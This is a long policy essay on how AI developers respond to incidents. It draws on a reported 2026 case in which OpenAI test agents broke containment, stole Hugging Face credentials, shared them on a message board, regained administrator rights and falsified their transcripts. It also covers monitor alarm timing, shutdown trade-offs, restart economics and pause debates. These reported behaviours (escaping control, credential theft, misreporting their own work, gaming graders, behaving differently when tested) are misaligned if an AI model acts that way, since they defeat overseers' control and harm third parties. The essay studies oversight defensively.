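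Declaring a problem fixed does no harm at first, but it removes the reason for caution. OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity tests after repairing a flaw in the package store on July 6. The same models, still given impossible tasks and still willing to look for a way out, soon found one.

Until a developer knows what caused an incident, the hardest thing to judge is whether a related model is safe. On July 28, OpenAI announced that no model planned for upcoming release had taken part in exploiting Hugging Face. It gave the same assurance about Astra, its next major model, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). But according to OpenAI's technical report, the agents that regained administrator rights on July 19 ran on a model from Astra's family.

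OpenAI points out that this model had different post-training from Astra, and that post-training shapes much of a model's behavior. That is a good reason to expect Astra to behave differently only if the tendency came from post-training rather than from something the two models share. OpenAI had not published a test that could distinguish these possibilities. Astra did not take part in the attack, but that is little evidence of what it would have done with the same tasks and tools.

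### OpenAI's pauses

OpenAI's first restrictions were broad. On July 20 it blocked ExploitGym from running anywhere in the company and cut its research sandboxes off from outside networks. The next day it acknowledged that its new controls came "at the cost of research velocity".

In August OpenAI went further and paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release. *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Fortune, 2026) reports that smaller training runs and work on customer products continued, while the largest planned reinforcement learning runs remained on hold. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that the company shifted resources toward safety. On August 26 OpenAI was still holding the largest run until it had what it called "more evidence of alignment".

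OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told reporters that a series of research observations, rather than any single event, had caused the slowdown. He said the observations were made as capabilities rose faster than expected, and that they showed varying degrees of misalignment. Mia Glaese, who works on safety and alignment at OpenAI, said things were still far from normal. Executives did not estimate how long the delay would last.

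OpenAI described the cost of its investigation only as "great". Outside experts told Fortune that the company had probably spent between $4 million and $15 million on computing power to investigate the attack. That estimate leaves out the engineers' time and the delayed research, which may well have cost more.

The pause was voluntary, and a company can abandon a voluntary commitment when keeping it becomes expensive, which is also when it matters most. Anthropic once committed to pausing training of powerful models if their capabilities surpassed its ability to control them, but Axios reports that it rolled back that commitment in February 2026.

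### The 30-minute rule

OpenAI also changed what its staff must do when an alarm goes off. Its monitors read the chain of thought and actions of agents in training and tests, and the company aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting something concerning. The most severe alerts page responders at any hour. OpenAI expects responders to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes of the page that the alert is false.

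The new rule changes the burden of proof. On June 27 the responders correctly worked out what the agents were doing but let the test continue. Under the new rule, they would have had to pause if the alert had counted as severe, because they knew it was not a false alarm.

The rule also matters for OpenAI's estimate that its current monitors would have raised an alarm more than a day before the breach, because an alarm helps only if somebody then stops the run. The agents took less than 13 hours from first running code on a Hugging Face server to gaining administrative access across several groups of machines. Pausing the run when the alarm was raised would have been early enough to prevent all of this.

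But half an hour is too long if the first alarm comes late. On July 11, agents uploaded a booby-trapped dataset to Hugging Face at 04:35 UTC. Within three minutes, Hugging Face's server had returned secret configuration data, and by 05:04 the stolen credentials were on the agents' message board. Responders first paged at the moment of the upload could have followed the half-hour rule and still stopped the run just after the agents had shared the credentials.

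### The case against automatic shutdown

OpenAI wants to remove this delay. It is working on software that would end a test if nobody answers a page, and it eventually aims to make shutdown fully autonomous for severe problems. Autonomous shutdown would be faster than any human response, but it has serious drawbacks.

False alarms are the most obvious problem with stopping all training whenever a monitor raises an alarm. Suppose a monitor watches 100,000 runs a day, of which one is dangerous, and wrongly flags one in every thousand of the others. It would raise about 100 false alarms a day. If each alarm stopped all training for 30 minutes and the alarms came at random times, training would run for only about an eighth of the day. Staff would soon make the monitor less sensitive, and it might then miss the dangerous run. If each alarm instead stopped just the run that triggered it, only about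 100 of the 100,000 runs would lose half an hour.

Shutting down AI models can also remove a defense. Hugging Face's security team used its own AI agents to help detect and stop the intrusion, and was using open-weight models to reconstruct the attack when OpenAI made contact. OpenAI then gave Hugging Face special access to OpenAI's models to strengthen its security, while OpenAI used the same models to search its own infrastructure for weaknesses. If a severe alert had automatically disabled every copy of those models, the defenders would have lost them in the middle of the response. The monitors are AI systems too, so a developer has to make sure that a shutdown doesn't also turn off the ones watching the remaining agents.

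An abrupt stop can itself do damage. Suppose the dental company's agent is moving appointments to a new database. If the developer stops it after it has deleted the old records but before it has written the new ones, the shutdown causes those appointments to be lost. Somebody who wanted to disrupt the clinics might trigger a shutdown by sending the agent a message designed to make its reasoning look dangerous. And if the shutdown erases the agent's virtual machine, investigators lose evidence.

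These are good arguments against shutting down a whole model automatically, but they are weaker against stopping a single research run that has no users. A developer could freeze that run, keep its memory and let a person decide within the hour whether to resume it. For a service that people rely on, the automatic response could be narrower, such as blocking deletions and outside connections while the agent keeps answering questions. The proposed AI Kill Switch Act would require companies to be able to throttle models as well as suspend or shut them down, according to Rep. Ted Lieu's office's *AI models are escaping their cages. It’s time for a kill switch* (2026).

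### The Boeing 787

Regulators have let a dangerous technology back into use without knowing why it failed. On January 7, 2013, a battery caught fire in an empty Boeing 787 parked in Boston. Nine days later, another 787's battery failed in flight over Japan, and the crew made an emergency landing at Takamatsu. Two Japanese airlines stopped flying their 787s that day, and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) then grounded the US fleet.

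In March the transportation secretary, Ray LaHood, said the ban would stay until he was satisfied that the new battery design would keep the aircraft and its passengers safe, the German broadcaster DW reported. His condition did not include finding the cause. The FAA approved Boeing's changes on April 19, and airlines could fly the aircraft again once they had installed them.

Boeing had redesigned the battery assuming it might fail again. NTSB's *Auxiliary Power Unit Battery Fire* (2014) describes three layers of protection. Changes to the battery and its charger made each of the eight cells less likely to overheat. Insulation between the cells made it harder for heat to spread. In case it spread anyway, the battery was housed in a sealed steel enclosure, with a titanium duct to carry smoke and gas out of the aircraft.

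When flights resumed, investigators had good evidence of how the fires developed but not of what had started them. The NTSB later concluded that a short circuit inside one cell had set off the Boston fire. It ruled out overcharging and external short circuits, but could not determine what had caused the internal short circuit, because the heat had destroyed the evidence and laboratory tests were inconclusive. Investigators found manufacturing defects that can cause short circuits, but could not show that any of them had caused this one.

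The Japan Transport Safety Board concluded in its *Aircraft Serious Incident Investigation Report* (2014) that an internal short circuit probably caused the Takamatsu battery to overheat. The board could not identify what caused the short circuit, but suspected that cold weather might have contributed.

The enclosure was tested in January 2014, when a modified battery failed in a 787 parked at Narita airport. The Japan Civil Aviation Bureau's *Assessment Report* (2014) found that one cell had overheated and the other seven still worked. The area around the enclosure was clean, and the battery could still have supplied the voltage needed for flight. The other layers of protection had worked after the first failed. The bureau could not find the cause of this failure either and urged Boeing to keep improving the battery. FlightGlobal, an aviation news site, noted that all three investigations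 had traced the failures to an internal short circuit, but none had isolated its cause.

The 787 is a good precedent for restarting an AI system without an explanation, but only if the system's containment is as dependable as the steel box around the plane's battery. A burning battery can release only a limited amount of energy, and engineers can test the enclosure by making a battery fail inside it. OpenAI's agents, unlike a battery, looked for weaknesses in their containment and told other agents where they had found one.

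Boeing also put essentially the same battery back into the same aircraft, so its tests applied directly to the planes that flew. But an AI developer might test its containment with one model and then use it for a more capable one, which may find a way out that the first model did not.

### When is restarting cheaper than waiting?

Suppose a pause costs a developer $20 million a day, while restarting would bring a 1% chance each day of another incident that causes $5 billion in losses. The expected loss from running is then $50 million a day, so the developer should stay paused.

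Suppose that better isolation cuts the chance of a recurrence tenfold, to 0.1% a day. The expected loss falls to $5 million a day, so restarting is $15 million a day cheaper than waiting, even though nobody has explained the incident. The two options cost the same when the daily chance of a recurrence is 0.4%, because 0.4% of $5 billion is $20 million.

This calculation assumes that the same party pays for the pause and the incident. If the developer had to cover only a tenth of the losses, a 1% daily chance of an incident would give it an expected loss of $5 million a day, and it would save money by restarting. But restarting would leave everyone together $30 million a day worse off on average. A developer can therefore calculate correctly and still make a decision that is bad for the public.

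The 1% estimate is also very uncertain. Suppose it comes from one serious incident in 100 days of running. If incidents happen independently at a constant rate, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.025% to 5.6% a day. The expected loss could be between about $1 million and $280 million a day, so the developer can't decide from this record alone whether to restart.

Not knowing the cause makes this worse, because the developer can't tell whether the past predicts the future. Perhaps the incident needed a rare combination of broken tasks that staff have since removed, and the chance of a repeat is 0.02% a day. Or perhaps the model has a general tendency that many tasks could trigger, and the chance is 2% a day. If the two explanations are equally likely, the average is about 1%, although the chance isn't 1% under either explanation. The expected loss is $1 million a day under the first,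 which would make the pause wasteful, and $100 million a day under the second, which would make restarting reckless.

A developer that knew which case it was in would restart in the first and wait in the second, at an average cost of $10.5 million a day. Without that knowledge, its best choice is to keep the pause, which costs $20 million a day. An explanation would save an average of $9.5 million a day, so an investigation that cost $15 million in computing power would pay for itself within two days.

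A risk estimate can be far off if it is based on the wrong comparison, as Boeing's was for the 787 battery. Before the plane entered service, the company predicted that a cell would vent (burst open and release gas) about once in 10 million flight hours, based on about 14,000 similar industrial cells that had never failed. The NTSB counted two such incidents in less than 52,000 flight hours, nearly 400 times the predicted rate. The industrial cells had a similar design but operated under different conditions. Similarly, a model's good record in customers' products may be weak evidence of how it will behave in a research test with fewer safeguards.

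The tenfold improvement from containment is also uncertain. If containment in the example either works as planned or makes no difference, its chance of working must be above two in three for restarting to be the better choice. After the failed repair of July 6, it would have been hard to be that confident in another repair of the same kind.

Restarting the system and watching for another incident would be a slow way to find out whether containment worked. Suppose the daily chance of an incident was 1% before containment. If it is still 1%, there is a 74% chance of getting through 30 days without an incident. If containment has reduced it to 0.1%, the chance of that rises to 97%. A developer that began by thinking the two equally likely should be only 57% confident in its containment after 30 incident-free days. It would need about 325 incident-free days to reach 95%.

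### What should permit a restart?

A developer can learn faster by deliberately trying to break its containment than by waiting. It should run the test in a copy of the new system that connects to nothing real, using a model at least as capable as the one it plans to run. The model should get the same kind of impossible task and a strong incentive to escape. Thousands of attempts could take less than a month. If the model gets through the first barrier, the developer can see whether the second one holds.

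Test conditions have to match real ones. Before the 787's first flights, the battery's manufacturer drove a nail through a cell to cause a short circuit, and the heat did not spread. The Japan Transport Safety Board found that the test had left out a ground wire used in the aircraft. With the wire connected, the same kind of short circuit destroyed the battery. An AI developer would make a similar mistake if it tested its isolation measures with a short limit on reasoning and then let agents work for days.

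Staff should also test the alarm by staging an incident without warning the people on call. They can measure how long it takes for a page to go out and for somebody to stop the run, and check whether anything keeps running afterward. A developer should not restart if it can't stop the model within the time its calculation assumes, or if it is still finding copies it missed.

If those tests go well, restarting in stages makes sense. OpenAI is clearing its workloads one at a time, and it did not automatically allow even lower-risk cybersecurity tests to resume. It also planned to gather evidence from smaller training runs before starting the largest. The developer should decide before restarting which result would make it stop again, because people who have just restarted an expensive project will be tempted to explain away a warning.

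Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, argued that developers should take "enough time" to meet reasonable safety standards rather than delay for a fixed period, as Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports. This is better than setting a date, because two weeks may be plenty for replacing a credential and far too little for testing a new sandbox. But someone has to define the standards before the pause starts to hurt the developer, which could otherwise adjust them to fit its release schedule.

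Not every restart needs to wait for a tested explanation. If it did, the Boeing 787 might never have flown again. A restart should wait for one when containment can't keep the possible harm to an acceptable level, for example with an agent that needs broad access to hospital records to do its job. When a restart relies on containment alone, the developer should have to keep investigating. More than a year after 787 flights resumed, the Japan Transport Safety Board asked the FAA to make sure that Boeing continued its investigation.

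### Who should decide?

It should be much easier to stop a model than to restart it. In the example, a mistaken half-hour pause costs about $400,000, while a mistaken restart could cost $5 billion. Any engineer on call should therefore be able to stop a run without asking a manager or fearing for their job.

The decision to restart should involve people who don't gain from an early restart. OpenAI says it will define who can approve a restart, and that an internal safety group and a committee of its foundation's board have reviewed its response. These checks are useful, but the company is still reviewing itself. Axios reported in August that several people who had led safety work at OpenAI had recently left, including Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems. It added that nothing guaranteed that OpenAI or Anthropic would take enough time before moving ahead.

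Outsiders would be more independent. The airlines grounded their own 787s within hours, but the FAA decided when the aircraft could return. According to the Los Angeles Times' *FAA approves fix for Boeing 787 battery*, the FAA sent inspectors to the places where crews were modifying the planes, and no modified 787 could fly until the agency had approved the work. By contrast, OpenAI told the White House voluntarily that it was delaying Astra. A government with the power to approve restarts would also need staff who could judge the tests, or it would have to rely on the company's judgment.

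People who would suffer from a long pause also deserve a say in the decision. A developer can compare its lost revenue with the possible damage, but a hospital that relies on the model knows which patients would wait longer. Officials might let the hospital keep a restricted version while research runs stay paused, since the two uses have different risks and benefits.

### What should officials tell the public?

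When the FAA approved the 787's new battery, LaHood said the changes "will ensure the safety of the aircraft". Boeing (2013) spoke of "continued confidence" in the airplane. The new protections worked at Narita, but passengers could reasonably have taken such statements to mean the batteries would stop failing. Norihiro Goto, who chaired the Japan Transport Safety Board, put it better the following year when he told reporters, "Maybe we have not found the cause but we have a workable solution" (quoted by Negroni in *Boeing FAA Don't Understand 787 Battery*).

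In the first days of an AI incident, people mostly need to know whether they are affected and what to do. If an agent had deleted records at several hospitals, a health minister could say this before anyone had read the agent's transcripts closely: "We have stopped the agent at all 40 hospitals that use it. Eleven have lost records, and they are contacting their patients. Please bring a list of your medicines to any appointment this week. We do not know why the agent did this. The hospitals are using an earlier version, which has not deleted any records so far but may have the same fault. We will report again at six o'clock."

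Officials should avoid guessing at a motive, because early guesses are persuasive and hard to correct. OpenAI called its July 21 findings preliminary, but it introduced its account of the motive with "all evidence suggests", and METR revised that account five weeks later. OpenAI would have been safer describing what the agents had done and adding that it was still studying why.

Publishing an incomplete account early is better than waiting until everything is certain. OpenAI published early partly to help other organizations defend themselves, and they could use its description of the attack method even if OpenAI was wrong about the motive. Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026) describes how other AI executives pressed the company when it gave no date for a fuller account. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, called for "radical transparency" and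 asked OpenAI to release the details of the hack for others to study, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*. Some details have to wait, since publishing an unrepaired flaw would help attackers, but officials can say that they are withholding something and when they expect to release it.

Officials should also be careful with numbers. If a minister announces a 0.1% daily risk based on an untested assumption about the cause, the minister will seem to know more than anyone does. It would be more honest to say how many tests the developer ran, what happened in them, and which result would make the government stop the model again.

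## Can human understanding be made to keep pace, and at what cost?

OpenAI's goblin audit relied on training records that the company could not have recreated afterward. Much of what an investigator needs has to exist before the incident, so a developer has to pay for it before anything seems wrong. People inside and outside AI companies disagree about whether developers should slow down until their staff can keep up.

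### A record of each decision

When an agent changes a training task, the developer can save a record of the decision along with the new version of the file. A useful record would include the model version that proposed the change, the alternatives it tried, the results it relied on, and who approved the change. It would also include a prediction, made before training starts, of the change's effect. In the dental clinic example, the prediction might be that a shorter time limit will make clean-up tasks faster without causing more deletions. If deletions then rise, investigators have a specific decision to examine.

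The prediction is the most valuable part, because a model can always write a plausible reason later. Agents should also be unable to edit the records, since agents in the Hugging Face attack falsified parts of their own transcripts.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), its voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, describes a planned "eyes on everything" state in which the company keeps central logs of all critical AI-development work. AI would search the logs for security threats, suspicious behavior by people or models, and training that conflicts with Anthropic's published principles for Claude. The policy doesn't require the logs to include the reasons for each decision, and logs that only AI reads do little to help staff understand the work.

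### People who can explain the changes

A developer could also assign each major change to a named employee, who would have to explain it to a colleague without a model's help. The developer would delay the change if the employee couldn't say what it does and what evidence would show that it was a mistake.

Asking employees whether they understand a change isn't enough. In 2002, the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil showed that people rate their understanding of everyday devices, such as zippers, lower after trying to write out how the devices work. This supports having employees explain a change, although it doesn't show that explaining prevents incidents.

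European drug makers already have a similar role, the "qualified person", who must certify each batch of medicine before the company can sell it. Anthropic has a Responsible Scaling Officer who approves relevant training and release decisions based on risk assessments, but its policy doesn't require anyone to be able to explain each change.

Keeping pace mainly takes staff time. If an employee needs two days to understand a major change, a developer that makes 50 such changes a week needs 20 people working full time to understand them all. If agents raise the number of changes to 500, it needs 200 people. The developer will then be tempted to call fewer changes major. Even without that temptation, OpenAI probably wouldn't have called the reward for ChatGPT's Nerdy personality a major change. Staff should therefore also have to explain a random sample of the changes labeled minor.

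### Practicing on a planted fault

In a drill, a few employees would secretly train a fault into a copy of a model. A second team would have to find the cause by a deadline, using the copy, its transcripts and its training records but not the newest model. If a third team did the same with the newest model, the difference between the two teams' results would show how much the staff depend on it.

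Anthropic has tried something close to this. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model to exploit supposed flaws in its graders, for example by adding chocolate to recipes where it didn't belong. Four teams then looked for the problem without being told what it was. Three found it, and the one that failed had no access to the model's weights or training data. This is good evidence that people can diagnose a planted fault if they have enough access. The exercise didn't test whether the teams' skills were fading.

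For *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tested 16 airline pilots in a simulator. The pilots' hand control of the aircraft had held up fairly well, even with little recent practice. They had more trouble with the thinking that manual flight requires, such as keeping track of their position and recognizing that an instrument had failed. Incident investigation consists almost entirely of this kind of thinking, which suggests that investigators should practice it.

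Drills take little staff time. If 20 people spent three days on one every quarter, they would use 240 working days a year, about as much as one full-time employee. But a developer would need years of drills to detect a gradual decline in its teams' success rate. If teams solved nine of the first 12, their true success rate could be anywhere from about 43% to 95%.

Anthropic's policy includes plans to test its model-auditing methods by trying to defeat them, which could involve planting faults. The policy doesn't require staff to work without the newest model. Developers might run such drills privately.

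### Keeping older models

An older model can keep a hospital running if the developer has to withdraw the current one, and it can review transcripts of an incident it took no part in. Saved checkpoints also help investigators find when a behavior began. Suppose a developer has 64 checkpoints from a training run, and a bad habit persists once it appears. Investigators can test the middle checkpoint, discard the half that can't contain the change, and repeat, finding the first checkpoint with the habit in six tests. This works less well for a habit that grows gradually.

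In November 2025 Anthropic committed to preserving the weights of all its publicly released models for as long as the company exists. OpenAI keeps at least some checkpoints, since Højmark and colleagues compared an early and a late one from the same o3 run. Their result is also the best evidence that checkpoints help find causes.

Storing old models costs little. The weights of a trillion-parameter model take up about two terabytes, so 500 copies would need a petabyte, at perhaps $20,000 a month. Keeping hardware and software ready to run the models costs more. An older model isn't fully independent if its answers helped train the new one, and it may be too weak to follow what the new one did.

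### Refusing to release what nobody can explain

A developer could keep a list of every serious anomaly in a model and refuse to release that model or a successor until it has a tested explanation for each one. This is the most demanding of the preventive measures. Anthropic found no definitive root cause for the biased reasoning behind the Mythos 5 incident. Unless it found one later, a strict version of the rule would have blocked the November release of Claude Mythos 5.2.

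A milder rule would require the developer to give a tested explanation of what triggers the behavior, but not of how training produced it. Anthropic could have met that rule for Claude Opus 4.7, because its replays showed that an explicit prohibition stopped the model's attacks. The developer would only need to list harmless habits like the goblins.

NASA's experience shows how such a rule can fail. In 1985, after hot gas had damaged seals in the space shuttle's boosters, a manager placed a formal constraint on launches. The presidential commission on the *Challenger* disaster found that the same manager then regularly waived it. In January 1986 a seal failed and seven astronauts died. Whoever grants exceptions to a release rule should therefore not be responsible for the release date. Outside evaluators should also be able to add anomalies to the list, or a developer could meet the rule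 by not looking for any.

Anthropic's policy requires the company to explain why it thinks a model's benefits justify its risks, but not to know the cause of every anomaly. In late November, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, 2026). This aim is broader than explaining particular anomalies.

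### Anthropic's threshold

Anthropic has decided what it will do if AI speeds up its research too much. Its policy sets a threshold that the company can reach in two ways. The first is for its models to become able to replace all of its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. The second is for the company to observe or expect its models to improve at twice the fastest sustained rate it had seen before AI contributed much to the work. In the second case, automation must also plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to accelerate further.

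Doubling here means making two years' progress in one. If training compute and algorithmic efficiency each used to triple every year, together they gave a ninefold improvement a year. At double the rate, the improvement would be 81-fold a year.

The threshold measures the speed of progress and doesn't track whether staff understand the work. In July 2026 Anthropic clarified that the threshold would not be met if the overall pace of progress stayed constant, even if progress would have been dramatically slower without AI. Staff could therefore lose track of much of the work without the company reaching the threshold.

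*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares three versions of Anthropic's securities filing. On October 26 the company warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until after it had happened. On November 2 it added that this had already happened. On November 10 it said it had met the threshold. A day earlier, it had said that Mythos 5.2 did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because one is about a single model and the other is about where the research is going. Cotra had already concluded from METR's findings that Anthropic was past the threshold.

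In the same filing, Anthropic warned investors that it "may lose visibility across certain processes" as Claude speeds up its work, and that people might find those processes hard to understand and control.

Once it meets the threshold, Anthropic must keep the "eyes on everything" logs, systematically assess Claude's behavior, including with interpretability, and pursue ambitious security research. It must also publish reports on this work and have at least one outside expert review them. If Anthropic removes so much from a public report that readers can't judge its conclusions, the reviewer must see a nearly complete version and can comment publicly. This check is valuable because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

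Reaching the threshold does not automatically trigger a pause. Anthropic promises to delay development in two situations that depend on its rivals. If it has clear evidence that nobody else will soon have a comparable model, it will wait until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained. If all its rivals with comparable models can make such a case, it will wait until its own safety measures are as good as theirs. Neither situation seems likely to arise soon, because several developers are close in capability and there is no agreed standard for safety. Anthropic says it would also strongly consider pausing in other cases.

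### The case for slowing down

On July 28, 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed its role in the Hugging Face attack, employees of the leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to help build the tools needed to slow AI development if that ever became necessary. More than 1,200 employees had signed by the next day (Nolan, 2026). The software developer Simon Willison (2026) later put the number of signatures at 1,324 and listed OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, among the signatories.

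The frontier lab employees who signed the open letter did not ask for an immediate slowdown. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, Mowshowitz considers this one of the letter's strengths, because people who disagree about whether to slow down now can still agree to prepare for a slowdown.

In September, Amodei went further, arguing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that developers must slow the improvement of their models now so that risk prevention can catch up. In a November sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he still rejected a complete halt as infeasible and undesirable. He proposed a law that would require risk assessments, audits and evaluators inside companies, and would set speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds ever better AI without people.

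As a first step, Anthropic will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it in research to improve future models. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) reports that the wait could grow longer. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Amodei also disclosed a training delay.

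In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) considers a 14-day wait hopelessly inadequate. He compares AI development to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, where the driver needs to stop, not slow down a little. He supposes that extremely dangerous capabilities might be six generations of Claude away, in which case waiting once per generation would add at most 84 days.

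Two weeks is also short compared with real investigations. OpenAI published its explanation of the goblins more than five months after it first noticed the pattern, and Anthropic took about two months to correct its first account of the Mythos 5 incident. In 14 days, staff could test a new model for known problems, but they could seldom explain a new problem.

Slowing development improves understanding only if it reduces the number of new anomalies relative to the number explained. Suppose staff can explain ten anomalies a month while new models produce 15. After a year, 60 are unexplained. Developing models a third more slowly would stop the backlog from growing but wouldn't reduce it. Clearing it would take six months with no new anomalies. Hiring 50% more investigators would also stop its growth, if the developer can find people with the right skills.

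### The case for continuing

Opponents of slowing down worry most about competition. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that when Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause in February 2026, an executive said unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post by an Anthropic employee, adds that the company had always reserved the right to revise its commitments if other developers didn't adopt similar ones.

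Anthropic also has a large financial interest in moving fast. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the company told investors it would lose to its rivals if it did not use AI to improve AI. Its argument about competition may be right, but Anthropic would have a reason to make it even if it were wrong.

Delaying a model's release is expensive. The policy analyst Dean Ball, quoted in Willison (2026), argues that developers recover much of the cost of training in the few months before competitors catch up. If a model would earn $10 billion in its first 20 weeks, and rivals release theirs on schedule, each week's delay costs about $500 million. But if every developer waited, each would lose much less, because no competitor would catch up in the meantime.

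The public also loses whatever a delayed model would have contributed. Amodei takes this loss seriously, partly because his father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later. How much is lost depends on the kind of delay. A hospital, for example, can keep using current models while a developer takes longer to train the next one.

More capable AI might also explain models better than people can, in which case slowing down would delay the explanations too. AI has improved quickly at finding errors in documents and problems in conversations. But the models that need explaining are becoming more complex, and OpenAI has found newer ones harder to monitor. The argument works only if AI's ability to explain models improves faster than the models become harder to explain, and nobody has measured whether it does.

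### Preparing society instead

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan consider AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly, but they think its effects will arrive only as fast as people and organizations change. They take AI-led research seriously without assuming it will lead to superintelligence. Their priorities are institutional reform and societal resilience, which they call the most neglected defense against AI risks.

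Resilience helps with unexplained incidents because it doesn't depend on an explanation. A dental clinic with separate backups can restore its appointments even if no one knows why an AI agent deleted them. Resilience also protects against models from developers that keep poor records or ignore agreements to slow down.

Kapoor and colleagues also see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and its performance on open-ended ones. Explaining why a model misbehaved is largely open-ended, so if they are right, developers shouldn't count on AI to close the gap in understanding soon.

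Their view is less reassuring about incidents that start inside AI companies. Hospitals may take years to adopt a new model, but developers use their own models in research almost immediately. The Hugging Face attack came from a model that OpenAI never meant to release. Resilience could have limited the damage outside OpenAI, but it would not have helped staff notice the message board in May.

### Is it cheaper to check an explanation than to find one?

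Staff can keep up without doing all the research themselves if they can cheaply check the explanations that AI produces, as they already can for many triggers. If an AI analyst picks the right one of ten possible triggers, staff need to replay only that one, which would cut the cost from $550,000 for testing all ten to $100,000. Staff don't have to trust the analyst, because the replays would expose a wrong answer.

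Explanations that trace an incident to training are much harder to test than to produce. A model can write one for a few dollars, but testing it by retraining might take months. AI makes this problem worse by producing more explanations than anyone can test.

Claims that something is absent are also hard to check. If an AI analyst reports no deception in 130,000 passages, staff have no particular passage to look at. Anthropic recommends that all developers consider, once AI does much of the analysis behind risk assessments, that AI systems may have manipulated much of the key evidence. It plans to work toward its industry-wide recommendations but doesn't commit to following them unilaterally.

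### Can tests replace knowledge of causes?

People who would proceed without understanding a model can point out that customers only need it to behave well. A few thousand realistic tests can be enough to show that a model avoids common failures under known conditions.

Checking for rare disasters takes far more tests. To show with 95% confidence that a failure happens less than once in a million runs, a developer needs about three million runs without that failure, and every test has to resemble real use. A model that detects when it is being tested may pass every test and still fail in use. The developer also has to repeat the tests whenever it changes the model, because it can't tell which changes matter without knowing what causes the behavior.

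A developer that knows what causes a model's behavior can better predict that behavior under conditions it hasn't tested. Once OpenAI knew that a reward signal favored goblins, it could remove that signal before training other models. The two sides could test how much this knowledge helps by having two teams predict a new model's failures before it is ready, one from what is known about its training and the other from the previous model's test results. If the first team's predictions were no more accurate, developers would have less reason to wait for explanations.

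### Can one developer slow down alone?

In June 2026 Anthropic argued that pausing alone would not be useful because it would only change who leads the field, according to Quartz (2026). A credible slowdown would need several leading developers in different countries to stop under the same conditions and to verify that the others had stopped. Anthropic said training runs are "far easier to conceal than missile silos", and that whoever cheats could take the lead. Its co-founder Jack Clark noted that rival nuclear powers had still agreed on limits.

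Yet both Anthropic and OpenAI slowed parts of their work in 2026 without waiting for such an agreement. OpenAI paused some of its training in August, and Anthropic introduced its 14-day wait in November. The disagreement is therefore about how much one company can slow down before it loses influence. If each 14-day wait delayed a developer's next model by the full two weeks and its rivals never waited, a developer with a 60-day lead could wait about four times before losing it, while one with no lead would fall behind the first time it waited.

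Going first may also change what rivals do. Amodei says that when new employees chose Anthropic for a particular safety practice and tell this to the companies they turned down, those companies become much more interested in the practice. This is his impression, and he has an obvious interest in believing it. The effect is also more plausible for practices that cost little than for a pause that costs $500 million a week.

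Evaluators inside each company could make a joint slowdown easier to verify, because they would see whether training had stopped. Anthropic has begun working with such evaluators. But evaluators can't detect a training run at a company that doesn't let them in, so a slowdown that includes China would also need an international agreement.

A developer acting alone can still keep records, preserve old models and run drills. These measures would take a small part of its budget and hardly delay its next model, so competition is a weak excuse for not adopting them.
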